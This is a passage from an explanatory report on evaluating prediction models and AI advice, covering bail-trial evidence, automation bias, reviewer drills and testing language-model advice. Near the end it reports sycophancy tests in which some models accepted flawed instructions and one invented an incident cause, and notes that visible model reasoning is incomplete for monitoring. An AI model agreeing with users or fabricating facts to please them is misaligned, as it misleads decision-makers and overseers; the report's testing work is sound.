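A prediction can also look right because acting on it did harm. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients a model expects to live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but radiotherapy works better on fast-growing ones. The hospital therefore withholds treatment from the patients it would help most, and they die early, as the model predicted.

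Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 patients with slow tumours and 40 with fast ones live for at least six months. Under the new policy, the figure for slow tumours is still 60, but only 20 of the untreated patients with fast tumours live that long. Twenty more people have died within six months, yet the model's AUROC has risen from 0.60 to 0.71 because survival now differs more between the two groups. Hospital staff who monitored only the AUROC would think the model had improved.

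Doctors sometimes use predictions to decide whom to treat. For small-cell lung cancer, van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score, which is meant to identify patients with a poor outlook so that doctors can spare them treatment that would probably be futile. The paper doesn't show that the score has harmed anyone. But if doctors withheld a treatment that would have helped, the patients' early deaths would seem to confirm the prediction.

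Whether a change in AUROC is good or bad news depends on what staff did before and whom they treat now. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work this out for a simple setting with two groups of patients, where staff previously treated either everyone or no one and the mix of patients stays the same:

| Before the system, staff treated | With the system, staff treat | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
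|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Patients likely to do well | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Patients likely to do well | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the top row. The bottom row applies if a hospital starts giving an effective treatment to high-risk patients who previously got nothing. The AUROC falls because those patients now do better, and a hospital that switched off the system in response would lose that benefit.

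Calibration can mislead in a similar way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model in this setting is well calibrated both before and after staff start using it, using it has not improved anyone's outcome. Either staff treated patients as before, or they changed the treatment only where it made no difference. On the ward, if 60% of flagged patients still got worse after the doctors treated them, the model would be perfectly calibrated even though the treatment had not helped.

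### Ways to recover the missing outcomes

The most direct remedy is to make random exceptions. The bank could lend to 20 of the 100 applicants whom only the system would approve, choosing them by lottery. If six default, the group's estimated default rate is 30%, and the system's overall rate would be about 11%, close to the officers' 10%, with 50 more people getting loans. But with only 20 loans, the group's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. The bank would also have to accept some losses to run the test, and a default can hurt the borrower too.

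On the ward, a random exception means withholding an alert. Of every ten flagged patients, three would get worse with an alert and about six without one. Ansari and colleagues consider withholding alerts hard to justify once staff rely on a system and it has become standard care. Releasing people by lottery when a judge thinks they are dangerous would be even harder to defend. An operator can limit exceptions to cases near the threshold, where either choice is reasonable, but will then learn only about those cases.

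In some organisations, decision-makers already differ in how lenient they are. Suppose a second officer approves 700 of 1,000 similar applications, and 95 of the borrowers default. Compared with the stricter officers, she made 100 more loans and had 35 more defaults, so about 35% of the extra borrowers seem to have defaulted. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) lists several studies that use differences between decision-makers in this way.

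The calculation assumes that applications reach officers roughly at random and that the lenient officer approves everyone the strict ones would. If she is a worse judge of applicants, some of the extra defaults come from her mistakes. The comparison also can't cover people whom every officer refuses. It requires no new experiment, but it relies on an applicant's chances depending on which officer reviews the application, an unfairness the bank should probably want to remove.

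Another approach is off-policy evaluation, which uses records of past decisions to estimate what would have happened under a different rule. Suppose 200 patients had similar records. Doctors treated 50 of them, and 10 got worse. Of the 150 left untreated, 60 got worse. To estimate the effect of treating all 200, the hospital counts each treated patient as four and estimates that 40 would have got worse, compared with the 70 who actually did.

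Off-policy evaluation is valid only if the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcome. If the doctors treated the patients who looked sickest but didn't record how sick they looked, the treatment is better than the estimate suggests. The records must also include some treated patients of every relevant kind. Joshi and colleagues recommend off-policy evaluation for choosing between systems before a trial, but say that researchers need to check how much the result changes if the assumptions are wrong. The evaluation itself puts no patient at risk, but a hospital that trusts a wrong result may adopt a harmful rule.

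An operator that doesn't trust any of these assumptions can still calculate bounds, the best and worst results consistent with what it knows. The bank's range of 6% to 22% is an example. Calculating bounds exposes nobody to a new risk, but they can be too wide to support a conclusion. D'Amour shows that their width depends on how many people the system would accept but the human decision-makers refused. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), when judges see information that is missing from the records, researchers may be able to get only bounds unless they add further assumptions.

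The remaining option is to randomise whether the decision-maker sees the advice. A person still makes every decision, so nobody is jailed or released at random. People whose cases are decided without the advice miss any benefit it brings and avoid any harm, so randomising is easiest to justify while nobody knows which is larger.

### The Dane County trial

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to offer a signature bond, which requires no money, or to set cash bail, a deposit the person must pay to be free before trial. The Public Safety Assessment uses age, criminal history and the current charge to rate the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and a formula turns the ratings into a recommendation. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court showed the assessment to the judge in even-numbered cases and hid it in the others (*Evaluating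 Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, 2025). A court employee numbered the cases in the order they arrived, so whether the judge saw the assessment was essentially random (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020).

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in the published version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. They count two kinds of error: a signature bond followed by a new crime, and cash bail for someone who would have committed no crime on a signature bond. The second kind is invisible in any single case. Imai (2025), in slides for a talk on *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, gives counts that show how randomisation gets round this. Per 1,000 cases, they come to:

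| | Judge alone | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 524 | 531 |
| Signature bond, new crime | 224 | 213 |
| Cash bail | 252 | 256 |

Cases were randomly assigned to come with a score or not, so both columns should contain about the same number of people who would commit no crime on a signature bond. With the score, the judge gave signature bonds to seven more of these people, so seven fewer must have received needless cash bail. Signature bonds followed by a new crime also fell by 11. Together, these changes mean 18 fewer errors per 1,000 cases, even though nobody knows how many needless bails there were in either column.

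A difference of 18 could easily be due to chance. A simple calculation from the same counts gives a plausible range from about 90 fewer errors to 55 more. The published analysis, which uses slightly different data and adjusts for recorded differences between cases, also found no significant improvement. The judge took some account of the score, agreeing with its recommendation in 76% of cases when the score was visible and 70% when it was not.

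No group of cases was decided by the score alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated bounds on how it would have performed. In 195 of the 943 cases where the judge didn't see the score, the judge gave a signature bond and the score recommended cash bail, and the outcomes are known. In another 89, the judge set cash bail and the score recommended a signature bond, so nobody knows what would have happened under a signature bond.

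Suppose 30% of the 195 went on to commit a new crime, the average for everyone in this group with a signature bond. Following the score would then have meant needless bail for about 136 people. It would have spared at most 89 people needless bail, if all 89 of the others would have stayed out of trouble, so it would have caused at least 47 more needless bails than the judge did. The total number of errors is less certain, and could be anywhere from 12 fewer than the judge's to 166 more.

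The real analysis had a similar result. The score alone would have led to substantially more needless bail than the judge's decisions. It would also have made more errors overall among non-white arrestees, but otherwise it was unclear whether it would have made more errors. Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the judge is preferable to the score for anyone who thinks a needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new crime. At lower ratios, the data can't show which is better. The 2024 version of the paper also covers violent crime, which the score alone predicted with significantly more errors.

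The researchers also gave the score's inputs to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and it too was harsher than the judge. It had much less information than the judge, who also had a police officer's account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the defence lawyer about the person's job and family. A current model with the full file might do better.

These results come from interim data covering around 40% of the cases in the trial. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final report, which compares outcomes in the two groups. Decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. For example, among people rated 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% got signature bonds when the score was available, compared with 58% when it was not. But 28% of people committed a new crime when the score was available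 and 27% when it was not, and missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly.

The trial has some weaknesses. As in other trials randomised by case, the judge's habits could carry over from one group to the other. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried to limit this by using only first arrests. Their method also assumes that the score affected people's behaviour only through the judge's decision. But Griffin and colleagues report that the lawyers could see the score too, and a lawyer might have warned a client about a high score.

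The analysis counts cash bail as the correct decision for anyone who would have committed a crime on a signature bond, even if bail did nothing to stop it. Griffin and colleagues estimate that bail could change the behaviour of only about 5% of the people arrested. If so, most of the "correct" bail decisions prevented no crime, and even a perfect risk score could have reduced crime only slightly.

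*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes judging each decision by what would happen under both choices. Some people would be rearrested under either choice, and some under neither. Bail would prevent a crime by a third group and provoke one by a fourth. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so this approach needs the stronger assumption that researchers know everything relevant that the judge knew. Imai and colleagues apply the approach to a sister trial in Utah, where judges decided from written files without a hearing and the researchers obtained those files. The assumption would be harder to defend in Dane County, where a lawyer could tell the judge something that never entered the record.

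## Can the people reviewing AI advice catch its errors?

In Dane County the judge made every decision, with or without the score. Many operators likewise expect a person to stop a system's mistakes before anyone acts on them, but this works only if that person notices the mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that this bias can lead people to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it.

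*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al.) reports an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the harm to those who read the faulty advice was probably greater than the difference between the group averages.

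The lower scores may reflect the ordinary effect of wrong information rather than a particular trust in AI. A misleading note from a colleague might have lowered scores as much, but the trial had no group that received the same errors from a person. It also had no group without advice, so it can't show whether faulty advice was worse than none. Some evidence from bail courts does suggest that recommendations sway people beyond the information they contain. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. Lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 40% more common in borderline cases. Whichever explanation is right for the doctors in Pakistan, a hospital that relied on them to catch ChatGPT's errors would have missed many.

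### How often people follow wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues found larger effects in an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

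| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used a stricter measure in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. The experts did better overall with the system, but in about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing faulty advice.

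The two results are closer than they look, because Rosbach and colleagues counted all cases, while the last column of the table covers only cases with wrong advice. The advice was wrong for 30% of the later mammograms. A loss of 37 percentage points on those is about 11% of all readings for the most experienced radiologists, and a loss of 60 points is about 18% for the least experienced.

When the answer is a number, advice can also pull people part of the way. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

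weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

An expert who first says 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. In the pathology experiment, the system's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's first estimate. That much influence is reasonable if the system is about as accurate as the expert and makes different mistakes, but too much if the system is less accurate.

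People also reject correct advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public did this more often than they followed wrong advice, which happened in 9% of trials. Cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, were less likely to follow wrong advice but still reluctant to follow correct advice. Results also vary between professions. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a small experiment in which participants, mostly nurses, trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The paper contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists, who relied mainly on their own judgement. An operator therefore can't rely on an error rate from another workplace and has to measure its own reviewers.

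### Explanations and confidence displays

Many designers add an explanation to each piece of advice so that the decision-maker can judge it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works with 301 people, most of whom had no specialist knowledge. Participants read a language model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. Their estimates hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities, which participants couldn't see, scored 0.75 to 0.78.

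Longer explanations made people more confident without making the answers more accurate or helping people recognise errors. The AUROC for recognising errors was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People did pay attention to such phrases, and they became better at judging which answers to trust when Steyvers and colleagues selected explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. But their own answers to the questions were no more accurate, probably because someone who suspects an error still needs to know the right answer. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old, though nothing about newer models makes a long explanation easier for a non-specialist to check.

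An explanation is more useful if it points to something the reader can check. *Trusting the Tool* summarises earlier experiments in which explanations sometimes increased over-reliance, but reduced it when checking the system's answer was easier than solving the problem alone. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI partners. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. However, players also tended to trust explanations that contained quotations or resembled the question's wording, though neither feature predicted whether the system was right.

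A simpler option is to display how confident the system is. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to predict whether others earned more than $80,000, most of them with help from a system that was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw the system's confidence in each prediction, and others saw how often it had been right about similar people. Both groups became better at telling when to trust the system, and showing its past accuracy on similar people seemed to help slightly more.

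Behzad and colleagues chose the test cases so that for half of the system's errors, the display wrongly suggested that the prediction was reliable. No display can warn people about errors like these. In the quiz tournament, when the AI partners disagreed with the human players, choosing an answer by the AI's stated confidence worked about as well as choosing at random. Before showing confidence figures to staff, an operator should therefore check how well the figures are calibrated on its own cases, especially those where experts disagree with the system.

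### Deciding first, then checking the facts

Another approach is to ask people for their own judgement before they see the advice. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance, since people can compare the system's conclusion with their own. But it can also make them defend their first answer.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested 70 US doctors working with a version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own answers first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the first group did significantly better. The AI did well on these cases when working alone, and the researchers planted no errors, so the results don't contradict the earlier experiments. Deciding first protects against wrong advice, so it helps little when the advice is nearly always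 right.

In the trial, doctors who decided first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The system's instructions were to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that its analysis often followed the doctors' answers anyway. An operator that wants two independent opinions should store the doctor's answer where the system can't read it.

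Recording a first judgement also lets the operator measure reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that if a person's initial view already matches the advice, nobody can tell whether she relied on it. If the operator records only final decisions, it can't even identify those cases. A clinic could record first judgements for a random one in 20 patients, which would provide a regular measurement with little extra work.

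Rereading the system's reasoning is unlikely to reveal an error if the reasoning is coherent but starts from a wrong or missing fact. The model described in the first section of this report, which recommended breathing masks, cited real guidelines but missed conditions such as vomiting blood. A doctor reviewing such advice could first ask which facts would reverse it, then look for them in the record or at the bedside. The screen could list these facts beside the recommendation, with links to the original notes.

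The evidence for this approach is indirect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewing an AI system's labels corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise reports that people defer more to advice that is hard to verify. Making it quicker to look up a kidney test may therefore do more good than telling doctors to be vigilant.

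### Asking a second model

An operator can also have one AI system check another, which is cheap and never gets tired. How much this helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of false claims that both accept:

shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the first model accepts 10% of false claims and the second accepts 5%. If their errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and both accept 0.5%, or 50 of every 10,000 false claims. If ρ is 0.3, both accept about 250. If the first model accepts every false claim that the second does, the number is 500, and the second model's approval hides all of its own errors.

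Different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that were wrong on questions about Colombian law chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of those questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

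*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) calculates how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth, using the same design effect as trials in which one clinician treats many patients. Nine models judged how pairs of sentences were related, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The panel was therefore worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent models. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6.

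Agreement between models is still some evidence that an answer is right. The panel's majority answer was right 72% of the time overall, and 90.9% of the time when all nine models agreed. But nine equally accurate, independent models would almost never have been unanimously wrong, and these were wrong on about one in 11 unanimous answers. A second model is therefore useful for finding disagreements for a person to examine, but agreement between models doesn't justify skipping the person's check. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors but hardly changed how often both accepted the same false claim.

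Agreement from an AI can also reinforce a person's mistake. In the quiz tournament, teams sometimes started with a wrong answer that one of their two AI partners shared, while the other had the right one. These teams failed to switch to the right answer 64.5% of the time.

Even so, a warning based on other models can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a red, amber or green light and the average percentage rating that three models from different families gave the advice. Doctors with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those without them, with a plausible range of 1.4 to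 13.9.

The trial can't show which of the two cues helped. The planted errors may also have made the lights look more useful than they would be in a clinic. The researchers chose these errors deliberately, so the three rating models had no reason to share them. The models are more likely to share ChatGPT's real errors, and the doctor would then see a green light beside wrong advice. An operator can test for this by collecting real errors from its own records and checking how many get a warning.

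### Overrides do not show whether review works

Overrides can increase the number of wrong decisions, although organisations often cite them as evidence that human review is more than a formality. Suppose a system makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 200 are wrong, and reviewers override 300. If 80 of those 300 were wrong, the reviewers caught 40% of the errors and missed 120. If they corrected those 80 but replaced the other 220, which were good, with bad decisions, there would be 340 wrong decisions (120 + 220), compared with 200 without any review.

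The table compares these reviewers with two other groups who also override 300 recommendations. It assumes that every override of wrong advice leads to a correct decision and every override of good advice to a wrong one.

| | Errors caught | Errors missed | Good advice overridden | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Overrides chosen at random | 6 | 194 | 294 | 488 |
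| Reviewers in the example | 80 | 120 | 220 | 340 |
| Better reviewers | 180 | 20 | 120 | 140 |

All three groups override 3% of recommendations, so the override rate alone doesn't measure the quality of their work. The operator has to find out how many overrides were right. In some of the 220 cases, either choice may have been acceptable. If fewer than 80 of them were real mistakes, the review reduced the number of wrong decisions. Even if all 220 were mistakes, the review would be worthwhile if following wrong advice did more than 2.75 times as much harm as rejecting good advice.

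Real overrides can be as poor as those in the example. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*) studied judges who could overrule an algorithm's bail recommendations. They used statistical methods to account for not knowing how people kept in jail would have behaved if released. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better, apparently because they used relevant information the algorithm lacked and reacted less to striking events. Banning overrides would have lost those judges' better decisions, while encouraging all judges to override more would probably have made decisions worse.

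Recorded reasons can help an operator tell useful overrides from harmful ones. In *Human review*, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator, says it expects organisations to log each override and the reason for it. Someone can later check a reason such as "patient is already on antibiotics", but not one as vague as "clinical judgement".

Accepted recommendations need checking as well, because a reviewer may have approved them without looking. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a hiring manager who considers a successful candidate's whole application but rejects another with a click because an automated process gave it a low score. Both would appear in the log as human decisions.

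### Planting errors to test reviewers

Airports have a well-established way to measure whether people notice rare problems. Security officers look at X-ray images of bags all day and almost never see a bomb. A threat image projection system inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The officer decides whether the bag is safe, and the system then shows her whether she found the planted item. After many such tests, the airport can calculate her hit rate, the share of planted items she finds.

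*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average hit rate of 88% for planted threat images at one European airport. At many airports, EU rules require officers whose hit rate falls below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they resume screening. The planted images also give officers practice and help them catch real threats, because people miss more threats when they seldom see one.

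In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024), Hunter and colleagues propose a similar exercise, called a reliance drill, to test whether a person can recognise mistakes in AI-generated advice. A hospital might add invented patients, some with wrong recommendations, to a doctor's list of cases for review. Inserting false advice into a real patient's record would be dangerous unless the software stopped the doctor from acting on it, so old or invented cases are safer.

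The drill also needs correct advice, including some that looks surprising. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error, so the operator has to count how often a reviewer rejects correct advice. That count shows whether a high catch rate comes from skill or from general suspicion. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* likewise separates threats found from harmless bags wrongly reported.

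An operator needs to plant many errors to measure reviewers' catch rate precisely. If reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 40%, but the 95% interval (the range of true rates reasonably consistent with that result) is about 28% to 54%. If they catch 80 of 200, the interval narrows to about 33% to 47%. Fifty planted errors may be enough to show that a department has a serious problem, but five per person are far too few to rank individual doctors.

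Planted test cases also need to look realistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 security officers to rate 600 planted images from the same airport. After the researchers adjusted for how they had chosen the images, 34% showed either a visible flaw, such as a gun that seemed to pass through a shoe, or an unlikely scenario, such as a weapon lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for items planted among loose objects in a tray and 8% for those planted in bags. Officers who learn to spot such flaws may score well without becoming better at finding bombs. A hospital that plants only absurd drug doses would have the same problem, and would do better to copy errors its AI system has made, in that system's usual style.

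### Reviewing a random sample again

Planted errors only measure how well reviewers catch the kinds of mistakes someone thought to plant. To estimate how many other errors reviewers miss, an operator can have experts re-examine a random sample of real cases. In the earlier example, reviewers accepted 9,700 recommendations, 120 of which were wrong. An expert who re-examined a random 500 of the accepted recommendations would find about six errors. Based on that sample, the reviewers could plausibly have missed roughly 50 to 250 errors in total. Since they caught 80, their catch rate could be anywhere from 24% to about 60%.

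The second reviewers should judge each case before seeing the system's advice or the first reviewer's decision, or they may be swayed in the same way. They also make mistakes, and if they wrongly object to 1% of the good recommendations in the sample, they will report about five false errors along with the six real ones, almost doubling the estimate. It therefore helps to have two experts discuss every apparent error before counting it. The operator should also re-examine the overrides, all 300 if possible, to find out how many improved the decision.

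Random sampling is inefficient when errors are rare. If one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong and reviewers miss every error, a sample of 500 will still more often than not contain no errors. The operator can sample more heavily where errors are likely or dangerous, such as among patients with unusual conditions, as long as it gives those cases less weight when estimating the overall rate. Planted errors are more useful here because the operator decides how many to include.

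Rare errors also make it hard for reviewers to stay alert. At that rate, someone who checks 50 recommendations a day would see one real error about every 20 working days. Errors were much more common in the experiments with doctors and radiologists, where 30% to 50% of the advice was wrong in the cases with errors mixed in. Reviewers may become suspicious when they see so many errors, or may miss more when errors are as rare as they are at work. Planting errors regularly could keep reviewers alert, but the measured catch rate would apply only while the planting continued.

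Time pressure is another reason to test people under normal working conditions. Rosbach and colleagues gave the pathology experts a time limit for half the images. The experts were no more likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong one, but they relied more on the system, and when they did go wrong, their estimates were further from the truth. An operator that counted only how often reviewers followed bad advice would have missed these effects. The ICO recommends manageable caseloads, which an operator can check by calculating the review time needed. If a proper check takes three minutes, 10,000 recommendations need 500 hours, so a department that allows 100 hours gives its reviewers 36 seconds per case.

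Finally, being watched can make people rely on a system's recommendations either more or less, without improving their decisions. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers followed AI recommendations less when a human-resources evaluator could see how much they relied on them. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found the opposite among judges facing re-election. Just before the vote, the judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by the defendants they released changed little.

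The ICO suggests "mystery shopping" exercises, which use deliberately misleading information to check whether reviewers' input is meaningful. Staff should know that these tests take place, since secret ones could destroy their trust in the operator, but they shouldn't know which cases are tests. The operator can compare the share of planted errors that reviewers catch with the share of real errors they catch, which it estimates by re-reviewing ordinary cases. If reviewers catch 80% of the planted errors but 40% of the real ones, they are probably recognising the tests, or the planted errors are too easy to spot.

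## How is advice from a language model or agent tested?

Human review works better if the operator already knows where a system tends to go wrong. Back-tests and silent trials can show this for a score, but advice from a language model is harder to test. Unlike a sepsis score, which is a single number, a model's answer to a question about a patient can take many forms, and someone has to decide which of them are right. The model may answer differently if the doctor asks again. It may call deterioration "possible" without giving a probability to compare with a threshold. The designer can replace the model with a new version, so last month's test may describe a system that the hospital no longer uses. There are also fewer established methods for testing such advice, and current US guidance on how banks should validate models excludes generative AI, which includes language models.

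### Choosing the cases and the possible actions

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to advise doctors at night about patients on the wards. It could start by listing what a doctor might do: visit now, ask the nurse to repeat the measurements, or leave the patient until the morning round. Two clinicians, working separately, then match each of the model's answers to one of these actions without knowing which action was right. Differently worded answers count as the same advice if they lead to the same action. An answer such as "monitor closely and consider review if concerned" may not match any action, and the hospital should count it as unclear because a busy doctor would also have to guess what it meant.

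The test also needs cases that the model can't have learned. A language model's training text may include a published case along with its diagnosis, so a right answer may come from memory. The hospital can avoid this by using cases whose outcomes became known after the model's training data ended. It will need newer cases once the designer releases a model trained on later data. If the model can search the web, the hospital also has to stop it from looking up the answer.

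For each case, the hospital can ask the model for the probability that the patient will get seriously worse within 12 hours, then check the calibration and Brier score of these probabilities as it would for any other forecast. It can also compare the probability with the advice. If the hospital's threshold for acting is 10%, a model that gives a patient a 30% risk and recommends waiting isn't applying the hospital's policy.

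### Running each case several times

In an invented example, the hospital gives the model 100 past cases ten times each, using a new session every time so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. To keep the arithmetic simple, the only actions are to visit the patient now or to wait. Experts agreed that 20 of the patients needed a visit and 80 could wait.

| Right answers in ten runs | Patients who needed a visit | Patients who could wait | Total right answers |
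|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 74 | 840 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 56 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 24 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| All cases | 20 | 80 | 920 |

The model is right 92% of the time. If the hospital had run each case only once, it would have seen about 92 right answers and missed that the advice on 14 patients varied from run to run. Ten of those 14 needed a visit. The model's answers were right 76% of the time for patients who needed a visit, compared with 96% for the others.

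Running every case many times and using the most common answer would make the advice consistent, but it would still be right for only 92 patients. Of the 20 who needed a visit, only 14 (70%) would get the right advice, because the six patients for whom the model was right four times in ten would now get the wrong advice every time.

A better use of repeated runs is to refer a case to a doctor whenever the answers disagree. Two runs would disagree for about six of the 14 patients, and five runs for about 12. No number of runs would identify the two patients for whom the model is always wrong. If the model gives the wrong advice on a case one time in 20, ten runs have only a 40% chance of including an error.

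### Changing details in a case

The hospital can also change one detail of a case at a time and see whether the advice changes when it should. Clinicians need to agree beforehand on which changes matter. For a patient who can safely wait, the list might look like this:

| Change | What should happen to the advice |
|---|---|
| A different surname | Stay the same |
| Blood results in a different order | Stay the same |
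| Breathing rate of 28 instead of 16 | Change from waiting to visiting |
| Breathing rate missing | The model should ask for it |
| The doctor adds "I'm sure she needs a visit" | Stay the same |

Some answers will change by chance, so the hospital needs a baseline. In the example above, two runs of an identical case disagree about 6% of the time. If the advice also changes in about 6% of cases when only the surname is different, there is no sign that the surname matters. If it changes in 15%, the surname probably has an effect.

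The last row is a test for sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) tested four models on business problems that included a flawed instruction. One instruction counted 100 users in the first month as "broad market adoption" of a product meant to relieve global loneliness. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 accepted this, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet objected. Another instruction required a company to move half its bottle customers to tubes while keeping bottle sales at their current level. Gemini and Claude objected, GPT-5.1 identified the problem but tried to work around it, and DeepSeek accepted the instruction. DeepSeek was also the only model that complied with an instruction to invent the cause of an incident to meet a customer's deadline.

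The researchers used only one scenario for each kind of flaw, so these 12 results can't be used to rank the models, all of which now have newer versions. The bottle target could also in principle be met, if new customers replaced those who switched. An operator would need to test many cases, each with and without the user's opinion. The user should be right in some cases, because a model that always objects is no more useful than one that always agrees.

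Ozturk Birim and colleagues also wrote 30 business scenarios, each with three ambiguities, such as an undefined goal or two conflicting instructions. Management experts answered a model's questions about the ambiguities, and Gemini then gave advice on versions with three, one or none left unresolved. Its average score for following the stated constraints rose from 3.15 to 4.53 out of 5. The clarified versions contained more information, so any competent adviser should have scored somewhat higher on them.

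In one scenario, Gemini recommended the same action before and after clarification, but its first answer included a guess about what an upcoming safety summit would decide. Comparing only the recommended actions would not have revealed the guess, so the operator should also check a sample of answers for invented facts. Reading the model's reasoning can't replace these tests, because visible reasoning is an incomplete record of how a model reached its answer, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

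### Simulated patients

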